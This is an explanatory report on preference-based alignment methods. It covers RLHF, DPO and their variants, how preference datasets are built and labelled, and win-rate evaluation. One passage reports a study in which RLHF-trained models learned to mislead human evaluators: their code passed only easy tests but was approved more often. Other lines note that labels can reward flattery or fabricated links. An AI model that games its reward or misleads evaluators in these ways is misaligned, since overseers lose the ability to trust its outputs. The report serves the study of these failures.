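# Benchmarks for testing preference-based alignment methods at scale

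## What is preference-based training, and what would show that it works?

Preference-based training is a family of methods that adjust a language model using comparisons between answers. A person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training then makes the model's answers more like the preferred ones. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers used it in 2017 to train agents for Atari games, and OpenAI's InstructGPT made it the standard method for chat assistants in 2022. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes preference-based training as one of three kinds of post-training, the work that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The other two are imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can verify.

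Comparisons are useful when nobody can write down what makes an answer good. For example, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Most readers can pick a favourite, even though there is no answer key for ranking the poems. This also makes the training hard to test, because there is often nothing to check the readers' choice against.

### From a preference pair to a reward model

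Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function that returns the largest number in a list. One answer is twelve lines long, with comments, a worked example, and a loop that starts from `best = 0` and replaces `best` whenever it finds a bigger number. The other is one line, `return max(numbers)`. A labeller in a hurry picks the longer answer because it includes an explanation. The dataset now holds a preference pair: the prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The labeller missed a bug in the chosen answer, which returns 0 for a list of negative numbers even though 0 is not in the list.

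The model being trained is called the policy, written π. Given a prompt x, it defines a probability distribution over answers y. It generates an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. These products are tiny, so the calculations use logarithms. Before preference training, the model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate example answers. A frozen copy of the SFT model then serves as the reference model, π_ref, which is used to measure how much the policy has changed.

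Learning from the pair requires some assumption about how choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives every answer a score r and assumes that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

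y_c is the chosen answer and y_r is the rejected one. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and scoring y_c 0.8 higher than y_r gives 69%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability.

A reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that produces such a score. Its training loss on one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the recorded choice:

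$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the commented loop at 1.2 and the one-line answer at 0.4, the loss is 0.37. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.17. Training over many thousands of pairs pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones.

The Bradley-Terry assumption is strong. If people prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, the formula implies that they prefer A to C with probability 0.778, as Zhang and Ranganath (2025) point out in *Preference learning made easy*. Real choices can violate this assumption, and Raheja and Pochhi (2026) list two common violations in the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. Preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and different labellers can want different things, which a single score cannot represent.

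### The objective, and training on the policy's own answers

Most methods in the family start from the same objective, expected reward minus β times a KL divergence:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers that the policy writes. It is zero if the policy is identical to the reference model. If every answer the policy writes is twice as probable as under the reference model, the divergence is log 2, about 0.69. The constant β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence. Training includes the penalty because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. The penalty also discourages the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

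Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the older way to optimise this objective. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the penalty. Suppose a new version of the list function scores 1.5 and has a log-probability of −30 under the policy and −36 under the reference model. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.6 and the net reward is 0.9. PPO raises the probability of answers that did better than expected and lowers the rest, limits each update to a small step, and then samples again. Training examples generated by the policy itself, as here, are called on-policy data, while answers from any other model are off-policy. Human labellers take no further part. If they tended to like comments and worked examples, the reward model may score those features highly, and PPO will then train the policy to produce more of them, whether or not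 the code contains the bug.

### Training directly on pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop both the separate reward model and the sampling. Their method, DPO, rests on the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The objective for one prompt equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on the policy π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so the best policy is π*.

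The formula is useless as it stands, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Taking logarithms helps. Let Δ_π(y) stand for log(π/π_ref), the log-probability of answer y under a policy π minus its log-probability under the reference model. Solving for the reward then gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Delta_{\pi^*}(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the Z(x) terms cancel. Putting the trainable policy in place of π* turns the reward-model loss into a loss on the policy:

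$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_{\pi}(y_c) - \beta\,\Delta_{\pi}(y_r)\big)$$

Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward: β times the change in an answer's log-probability since training began.

For the list function, suppose the reference model assigns a log-probability of −40 to the long chosen answer and −12 to the one-line answer. The policy starts out equal to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. After some training, the policy's log-probabilities are −38 and −15. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are now +0.2 and −0.3, the gap is 0.5, and the loss has fallen to 0.474. Further updates from this pair are also weaker, because DPO weights each pair by the probability of the wrong order under the implicit rewards, which has dropped from 0.5 to 0.38.

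This is progress by the measure that DPO optimises, but the rejected one-line answer is still about ten billion times as probable as the chosen one because it started so far ahead. The loss would be the same, 0.474, if the log-probabilities had fallen to −43 and −20. Both answers would then have become less probable, and the policy would have shifted probability to other answers that no labeller compared. Lambert describes such a joint fall as one of DPO's core issues.

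DPO has many variants. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces DPO's log-sigmoid loss with a squared error that pulls the gap between the chosen and rejected answers towards a fixed target. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a "good" or "bad" label on each answer, and weights good and bad answers differently. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops the reference model and compares the answers' average log-probability per token, with a required margin between them. Lambert judges that the choice among these algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data.

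### Three things a test can measure

Evaluators can test the trained policy by measuring its agreement with preference labels, asking a judge to assess its new answers, or checking an outcome independently. The list function example shows how much these tests differ.

| What the test measures | Procedure | What counts as success for the list function |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with preference labels | Compare the model's scores or probabilities for two stored answers | The commented loop comes out above `max(numbers)` |
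| A judge's opinion of new answers | Show a person or an LLM judge a fresh answer beside another model's | The judge prefers the fresh answer |
| An independently checked outcome | Run the fresh program on test cases | Given −5, −2 and −9, it returns −2 |

Researchers usually summarize judges' opinions with the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. For programs, they usually report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test.

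Agreement with labels has more than one definition. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) distinguish reward accuracy, which compares implicit rewards, from ranking accuracy, which tests whether the policy itself gives the chosen answer the higher probability. The half-trained policy above gets the pair right by reward accuracy but not by ranking accuracy. Most of the preference-tuned models they examined, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets. Longer answers have lower probabilities, but this explains only part of the result. On one validation set, correcting for length raised four models' ranking accuracy from 40–42% to 53–54%.

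Even perfect training would not always make the chosen answer more probable than the rejected one. Chen and colleagues show that at the optimum the ratio of chosen to rejected probability equals the reference model's ratio times (α/(1−α))^(1/β), where α is the share of people who prefer the chosen answer. For the list function, with β = 0.1, the chosen answer would become the more probable one only if more than about 94% of people preferred it.

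Even high agreement with preference labels would show little about whether training worked. Zhang and Ranganath asked which evaluations of a model the preference data alone can justify, and set two conditions. First, when there is only one prompt, and the model and its competitor each give one fixed answer, the evaluation must rise with the probability that people prefer the model's answer. Second, it must weight prompts, answers and competing answers by how often they occur. They proved that only win rate, or a version of it that rescales the preference probabilities, meets both conditions. Accuracy on stored pairs fails the second because the model may almost never write the stored answers. The proof covers only what follows from preferences, so it does not apply to unit tests, which use other information.

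*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small, extreme example of this failure. A reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers and gives none to a third. The only training pair ranks the first answer above the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second answer's probability is zero, so a policy that gives the first answer 0.1 and the third 0.9 minimizes the loss. That policy agrees with the training label, but 90% of the time it writes an answer nobody has evaluated. A real language model gives every answer some probability, so the exact zero is artificial. Still, Xu and colleagues saw a milder form of the failure in a toy experiment with eight prompts, eight answers and small neural networks, where DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23.

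Language models show the same split between recognising good answers and writing them. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained 770-million-parameter policies with the same IPO loss, either on stored pairs or on the policy's own fresh answers. An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for human judgement throughout. Policies trained on stored pairs learned to classify 60–70% of those pairs correctly. Policies trained on their own answers stayed at about 50% or slightly below, but had higher win rates. Among the policies trained on stored pairs, accuracy had little correlation with win rate. However, Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, while the policy was still close to the reference model, and moved in opposite directions once the policy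 had drifted too far from it.

A judge's approval can also diverge from the checked outcome. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter coding model on APPS, a set of programming problems with about 34 tests each. A program earned the training reward by passing only the two simplest tests, a rule chosen to imitate the quick checks that people had made in a pilot study. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and could write and run tests. They approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs the model wrote after training than of those it wrote before, while the share that passed all the tests barely rose. On problems that the model got wrong both times, the students wrongly approved 29.6% of the programs from before training and 47.9% of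 those from after.

Wen and colleagues' programming experiment had few participants, and the rise in each person's overall rate of wrong verdicts was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). A parallel experiment on reading comprehension gives stronger evidence. Mistaken approval rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, and the same test on overall wrong verdicts gave p = 0.003. This experiment is also closer to ordinary practice, because its reward model was trained on real human preferences from the Chatbot Arena website. When the researchers rewarded full correctness instead, correctness did improve, so the problem was the reward and not PPO.

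Checking outcomes also has limits. A program can pass every test and still be unreadable, and some tasks, such as writing a poem, have no tests.

### What "at scale" can mean

The phrase covers at least four kinds of growth, and a result about one of them says little about the others.

Scale can mean more parameters. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters and named models orders of magnitude larger as future work. Xu and colleagues went up to 34 billion, and Lambert counts the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron 4 among models trained with DPO or a variant. The Nemotron case shows that developers found the method usable at that size, but not that it beat an alternative.

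It can mean more preference pairs. The Anthropic dialogue data in the original DPO experiments held 170,000 conversations, each ending in one labelled pair.

Scale can mean more optimisation: more training steps, more computing time, or a larger KL divergence from the reference model. More optimisation does not reliably improve results. Tang and colleagues found that win rates first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, on all four of their datasets.

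Scale can also mean harder tasks. The easiest task in the DPO paper, by Rafailov and colleagues, was to continue a film review in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward. Xu and colleagues included competition programming. The two groups also disagreed about which method was better. On summaries of Reddit posts, Rafailov and colleagues measured win rates against human-written summaries of about 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO. Xu and colleagues found PPO ahead on every task, but they had changed the tasks, used larger models and tuned PPO more carefully, all at once.

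## How are large preference datasets built, and what do their labels record?

A preference dataset is a long list of pairs like the one for the list function. Its builders decide where the prompts come from, which models write the answers, who compares them, what options the labellers have, and which pairs to throw away. These decisions determine what "chosen" means. In the list-function example, "chosen" meant a hurried reader liked an explanation. A labeller who had to test both programs on negative numbers would have chosen the other answer.

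### Choosing the prompts

One of the first large public preference datasets covered a single task, summarizing Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's TL;DR comparisons, which pair two summaries of the same post. (Reddit users mark their summaries "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read".) The researchers kept 123,169 posts from forums that a general reader could follow. To reduce the effect of length on the choice, they included only posts whose original summary ran to 24–48 tokens. Even so, length differences explained about a third of the advantage that their 6.7-billion-parameter model had over one trained only by imitation. Each label records which short summary the labeler thought better conveyed the post to someone who would not read it.

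Anthropic's HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") covers open conversation. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, the crowdworkers asked for advice or help with a task and chose the more helpful reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one, but training treats the less harmful reply as the preferred one. Conversations continued from the chosen reply, so later prompts follow the more helpful replies in the helpfulness data and the more harmful replies in the harmlessness data. Bai and colleagues believed that this difference made it harder to train a single model to be both helpful and harmless, and advised others to continue harmlessness conversations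 from the less harmful reply.

Language models can also write prompts. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) used them for 77.6% of the 44,600 prompts in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a dataset from Peking University. They gave the models examples for each of 19 categories of harm and asked for questions at three levels of severity. This produces prompts about harms that users seldom ask about, but the mix reflects the researchers' categories rather than the frequency of real requests.

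NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) samples prompts from two public collections of real user conversations and balances the prompts by topic, difficulty and language. The dataset has 40,476 samples, of which 8,857 concern code, 4,918 concern science and mathematics, and 8,063 are in languages other than English.

In Arena 140K, the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers. Visitors to LMArena's website compare replies from two unnamed models, and LMArena (2025) compiled the dataset from about 140,000 votes cast between 17 April and 25 July 2025. The labels record whether an answer satisfied the person who asked for it, which a hired labeller cannot know for certain. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* page, which lists 128,287 comparisons between 53 models, notes that prompts almost never recur. With only one vote on each pair, it is impossible to calculate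 how many other people would have agreed. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* also warns that people judging answers to their own questions may reward a model for agreeing with them.

### Sampling the answers

A labeller can only choose among the answers on offer, so "chosen" means better than the alternative, not necessarily good. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to check 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the model flagged 82.2% of the chosen answers as unsafe. In one pair, the user asks how to hide a license plate in order to steal petrol. The chosen answer discusses where to put the plate, while the rejected one is only a question about whether anything would help.

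HH-RLHF has the opposite problem, since the same filter classed 87.2% of its rejected answers as safe. Only 16% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and 8% of the HH-RLHF pairs had a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. These figures depend on one model's judgement of safety, but they show that training on "safety preferences" need not teach a model to refuse, because most of these pairs contain two unsafe answers or two safe ones.

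The differences between two answers also depend on which models wrote them. Ji and colleagues used small Llama models that had been trained to follow instructions but lacked the safety training that chat models get. They sampled with high randomness and picked second answers whose wording differed from the first. HelpSteer3-Preference draws on 17 models, including a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron 4, and takes the two answers to each prompt from different models. Two models usually differ in both style and quality, which a single label cannot separate. Many developers prefer on-policy answers, which come from the model being trained, because the labels then cover the kinds of mistakes that model makes.

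The answers in HH-RLHF come from successive versions of a 52-billion-parameter model, and this history explains why papers disagree about the dataset's size. The published files fall into four subsets, which *CLHA* (2024) counts as follows:

| Subset | How the model produced the answers | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, base | Early model, before any preference training | 42,537 | 2,312 |
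| Helpful, base | The same early model | 43,835 | 2,354 |
| Helpful, rejection-sampled | Best of several samples (usually 16) by a reward model's score | 52,421 | 2,749 |
| Helpful, online | RLHF-trained models, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,007 | 1,137 |
| Total | | 160,800 | 8,552 |

Papers that report about 160,000 or 161,000 pairs, such as *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) and *RLTHF* (2025), count only the training files. Adding the test files gives 169,352, which *BPO* (2024) rounds to 170,000, as the original DPO paper did. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes only the two base subsets, which contain about 86,000 pairs. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports 70,781 training pairs because it excludes samples longer than 512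 tokens.

These counts overstate the variety of the data, because a typical conversation supplied about four comparisons. In the safety work at Peking University, crowdworkers compared three to six answers to each prompt, so a single prompt with six answers can produce 15 pairs.

Papers also report different counts for the TL;DR comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues reported 64,832, *RLTHF* gives 93,000, and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) gives 92,000. Two papers that name the same dataset may therefore have trained on different amounts of data.

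### Labellers and their instructions

The labels in OpenAI's TL;DR comparisons record the researchers' idea of a good summary, as applied by trained labellers. The researchers supervised the labellers closely because an earlier attempt had gone badly. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers picked the best of four summaries and matched the researchers' choice only 46% of the time, where random choice would give 25%. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. For the new dataset, Stiennon and colleagues trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their choices. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% of two-way comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%, where random choice would give 50%.

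Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers use their own sense of "helpful" and "harmful". They selected workers for the quality of their writing, not for their agreement with anyone. The workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor. The instructions said that lying isn't helpful, but the researchers didn't expect workers to check many facts, and workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. A policy trained on such labels could learn to invent links.

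HelpSteer3-Preference used more than 6,400 labellers from 77 countries and regions, and three to five of them judged each pair. Labellers needed a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for questions in other languages. They could search the web but could not use language models. The instructions for code covered comments and coding style as well as correctness, so even an expert labeller would have had a reason to favour the commented loop.

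This instruction may explain why a reward model that Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained on the code subset alone did little better than chance on the coding questions in JudgeBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can pick the correct one of two answers. It scored only 54.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suggest that the model had learned preferences about readability, which JudgeBench doesn't measure. If so, the score is low because the labels and the benchmark use different definitions of good code, not because the labelling was careless.

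The research group at Peking University asked labellers to judge helpfulness and safety separately. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that labellers agreed with one another 69% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 67% on which was safer, but only 62% when they had to give one overall preference. To give an overall preference, each labeller has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety, and labellers differ on this.

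The two qualities conflict often. *BPO* counts 83,400 entries in the group's SafeRLHF data, each with a helpfulness label and a safety label. Its authors kept only the entries where the two labels picked the same answer, which left about 55,000. In roughly a third of the pairs, then, the more helpful answer was the less safe one. (Ji and colleagues count 166,800 preferences in PKU-SafeRLHF, exactly twice 83,400, which suggests that they counted the two labels separately.)

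People also find it easier to judge whether an answer is safe than to make the comparisons that preference training uses. For *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset in the same series, crowdworkers agreed 82% of the time on whether a single answer was safe, but only 61% of the time on which answer was less harmful.

### Ties and strength of preference

On most labelling forms, labellers rate how much better one answer is than the other. The form for HH-RLHF had an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so labellers could not declare a tie. Bai and colleagues left out comparisons with the weakest degree of preference and gave all the others equal weight, so the training data do not show how strong the remaining preferences were.

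*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the NVIDIA dataset before HelpSteer3-Preference, also gave labellers no tie option, because the researchers wanted them to look harder for small differences. Labellers chose a number from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), excluding zero, or marked both answers invalid. Ties still arose when the researchers averaged several people's labels and rounded the result. For example, two labels of −1 and one of 1 average to −0.33, which rounds to zero. The researchers left these ties, 22% of the samples, out of training.

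Labels for preference strength in the same dataset can improve a reward model. The usual reward-model loss ignores strength and depends only on the gap between the scores for the two responses. One alternative requires a larger gap for stronger preferences by computing −log σ(gap − m), where m is the strength of the preference (1, 2 or 3). Another multiplies the ordinary loss by m, which gives stronger preferences more weight. On RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 comparisons for testing reward models, the ordinary loss and the required gap both reached 91.5%, and the multiplied loss reached 92.7%. When training started from a reward model that had already learned from helpfulness ratings, the three scores were 92.7%, 93.0% and 93.7%. The multiplied loss therefore scored about one percentage point higher than the ordinary loss in both cases.

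Ratings lose different information, because two answers can get the same rating even if labellers prefer one. The labellers had also rated each answer separately on a five-point scale. In later comparisons, they still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Dataset builders who turn ratings into pairs have to discard these cases or guess which answer was preferred.

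Arena 140K keeps more of the distinctions, because visitors can choose either model, a tie or "both bad". But the Stanford catalogue converts these votes to 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss or "both bad". A model therefore gets the same score when both answers were bad as when it lost to an excellent answer.

### Filtering, and why people disagree

HelpSteer3-Preference has one of the highest published agreement figures, a weighted kappa of 0.89. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and the weighted version penalizes larger disagreements more heavily. The figure describes the labels that remained after Wang, Zeng and colleagues kept the three most similar labels for each sample and dropped the sample if even those were more than two points apart.

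HelpSteer2-Preference used almost the same procedure and reports the effect of each step. The raw labels had a kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three closest labels and dropping samples with a wide spread raised it to 0.843, and removing the near-ties raised it to 0.878. Agreement rose only because labels and samples were removed. If three labellers give −2 and two give 2, the rule keeps the three matching labels and records a clear, unanimous preference for the first answer, although 40% of the labellers preferred the second.

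Agreement can also rise because the labelling gets better. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), the ratings dataset behind this work, at least two people reviewed every annotation, and kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706. But the team also excluded about half of all annotations, so the rise reflects both better labelling and selection.

Such filtering makes sense if a dissenting label is a mistake. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested that assumption on the individual labels behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four labellers each. They counted a pair as diverging when labellers preferred different answers, unless everyone had only a slight preference or none. In MultiPref 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2 24% did. Three of the researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes, allowing more than one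 per pair.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A vague prompt that allows two readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects differences between people rather than mistakes. The percentages are rough because the researchers based their final check on 50 pairs per dataset and agreed only moderately on the causes. The last row covers pairs where an answer contained an error that some labellers missed or thought unimportant, so it is not a measure of careless labelling. Studying disagreement also cannot reveal an error that every labeller missed, such as a bug in a program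 that none of them ran.

Turning a split opinion into one label changes what a reward model learns. Suppose three of four people prefer answer A. If all four labels enter the training data, the Bradley-Terry loss for this pair is lowest when the model gives A a 75% chance of winning, which means a score gap of log 3, or about 1.1. If only the majority's choice enters, as a single label, the loss for this pair keeps falling however large the gap becomes.

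Zhang and colleagues found this overconfidence in a reward model they trained on averaged HelpSteer2 ratings. The average difference between its scores for two answers was 1.57 where labellers agreed on a winner, 0.86 where most of them saw a tie, and 1.34 where they held strong and opposite preferences. The model was therefore almost as confident when labellers were sharply divided as when they agreed. Training on every individual label made the models less confident overall, but their scores still did not distinguish divided opinions from shared ones. The researchers got better results with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number.

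### Human labels and model-made labels

Human labels are expensive. Lambert estimates that a small contract with a labelling company costs about $500,000. Delivery typically takes six weeks, and Lambert expects buyers to throw away a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) cites an estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on preference data for its Llama 2 models, but Meta released none of that data. A language model can produce labels within hours, and nobody has to recruit or train labellers.

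Little human preference data is public, partly because of its cost and partly because contracts with labelling companies often forbid publication. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Lambert's lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* makes the weaker claim that very few open models come with such data, and gives HelpSteer as the best example. NVIDIA's HelpSteer series contains the largest recent human datasets released for models. Arena 140K is larger than HelpSteer3-Preference, but it records website votes and is not the training data of a particular model. Outside researchers therefore know very little about the labels behind the most widely used assistants, and many teams use model-made labels instead.

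The best-known early dataset of this kind is *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, rated answers from other models. Users of the dataset usually pair the highest-rated answer with a random lower-rated one. To test the labels, Cui, Yuan and colleagues asked three people to compare 400 pairs of answers from four sources, with ties allowed. GPT-4 matched an individual person 59.7% of the time and the majority of the three 68.6% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The people matched one another about as often as GPT-4 matched them. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports a similar result for the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, which agreed with a human consensus 60.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for an additional person.

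By this standard, even the models of 2023 were about as good as one more labeller. But the standard is incomplete, because labellers with equal agreement rates can make different kinds of mistakes. If people err independently, adding more of them cancels much of the error, whereas a model's bias towards long answers affects every row and doesn't cancel as more rows are added.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues, whose own dataset relies on people, list three drawbacks of GPT-4's labels. GPT-4 favours its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. Its 86% accuracy on RewardBench limits the quality of any dataset it labels. OpenAI's terms of use can also restrict commercial use of the data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues cite 2023 measurements in which an answer's position affected 25% to 75% of judgements by GPT-4 and Claude. Their own human labellers preferred the second answer in 41.6%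 of cases and the first in 36.5%, a small gap that may partly be because stronger models more often wrote the second answer. Builders can remove much of a model's position bias by shuffling the answers, but its bias towards certain styles is harder to remove.

Human labels have their own biases. Lambert lists preferences for long answers, certain kinds of formatting and flattery. Labels can also vary with the labellers' employer. In HelpSteer3-Preference, labellers at Scale AI mostly recorded clear preferences, while those at the company Translated, who handled the multilingual prompts, more often recorded slight ones. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the two groups were trained differently, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier.

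Human labels are not better by default either. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues point to an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter reward model did little better than chance on RewardBench's hardest conversations, whether it was trained on UltraFeedback's model-made labels or HH-RLHF's human ones. In another, 70-billion-parameter models trained on HH-RLHF and two other human datasets scored 60% or less on the same test, while one trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. All four datasets had human labels, so the difference lay in how the builders had produced them.

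In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combined the two kinds of label on a much larger scale. They collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. In the first stage, which produced about a million pairs, people checked a small portion thoroughly. The checkers had to look up factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves. Language models labelled further pairs after being shown similar pairs that people had checked. Over eight rounds, the researchers focused on pairs similar to those the current reward model got wrong.

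The second stage involved no people. If the reward model gave a pair's recorded winner more than a 50% chance of winning, the pair could stay unchanged. Otherwise, language models judged it again. The researchers also used a second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, to select labels. For many of the 26 million pairs, "chosen" therefore means that an older dataset's label agreed with a reward model's prediction. Selecting labels this way removes mistakes and can also remove preferences that are unusual but real.

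Liu and colleagues measured how much each kind of labelling in the first round changed the resulting reward model's average score on a set of benchmarks. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, which may be noise, while filtering by people added 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-checked examples improved their filtering by 0.9 points.

A second experiment shows that the human advantage came mostly from the checking. The starting reward model scored 71.0. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. Labels from people who also had a description of what a good answer to that prompt needed raised it by 1.1, and labels from the full procedure, which included search engines and language models, raised it by 3.2. The three groups of pairs were not identical, but reward models trained on them beforehand had scored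 within 0.6 points of one another. In the list-function example, a labeller following the full procedure would have had the code run and could have found the bug. Such a label is not purely human, since a language model helped to produce it. The language models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison does not show how well current models would label on their own.

### Keeping test prompts out of the training data

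The last step is to remove prompts that will be used as test questions, because a model trained on a test prompt can score well by remembering the preferred answer. Builders usually search the training data for prompts that match a test prompt word for word or share long passages with it, and delete them. This misses paraphrases and translations. In datasets of conversations, several pairs can come from one conversation, so a random split of the pairs could put one turn in the training set and the next turn in the test set.

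A simpler way to avoid overlap is to choose separate sources. Wang, Zeng and colleagues took their general and scientific prompts from a different collection than HelpSteer2-Preference had used, so that the two datasets would not overlap. Zhang and colleagues tested two leading reward models only on MultiPref because the models had been trained on parts of HelpSteer2. Overlap gets harder to avoid as datasets incorporate one another. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 reward models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data.

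Training and test data can also share a labeller, which a search for duplicate prompts will not reveal. GPT-4 labelled which answers were correct for some of RewardBench's difficult conversations. Wang, Zeng and colleagues argue that this favours reward models trained on GPT-4's labels, even if the prompts were not in their training data. They also found that the correct answers to RewardBench's mathematics questions appear in one format and the wrong ones in another, so a reward model can score well by recognising the format.

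Human labellers create the same risk. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warned in 2019 against having a model evaluated by the same people whose labels trained it. A good result shows that the model learned to please those labellers, but they may have been judging the wrong thing.

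## How are open-ended answers scored?

Most requests to a chat assistant have no answer key, so evaluators have a judge compare the trained policy's new answers with another model's. The judge may be a person or an LLM judge, which is a language model with written instructions for comparing or grading answers. Averaging the verdicts gives a win rate against one opponent, and combining verdicts on many pairs of models gives each model a rating.

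### From verdicts to a win rate

A typical test needs a fixed list of prompts, a baseline model's stored answer to each one, and a judge. The policy answers every prompt. The judge sees the prompt and the two answers without the models' names, and either picks a winner or gives the probability that the policy's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these results over all prompts, with a tie counted as half a win. The win rate depends on the baseline, since a policy that beats a weak model 60% of the time may lose to a strong one.

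LLM judges often favour whichever answer comes first, so careful evaluators show each pair in both orders. Suppose a judge prefers the policy's answer in both orders on 50 of 100 prompts, the baseline's answer in both orders on 30, and whichever comes first on the other 20. The policy's win rate would be 70% if its answer always came first and 50% if it always came second. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) treats contradictory verdicts as ties, which gives 60% here if a tie counts as half a win. Choosing the order at random for each prompt also gives 60% on average and needs half as many verdicts, but adds some chance variation.

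### From votes to a rating

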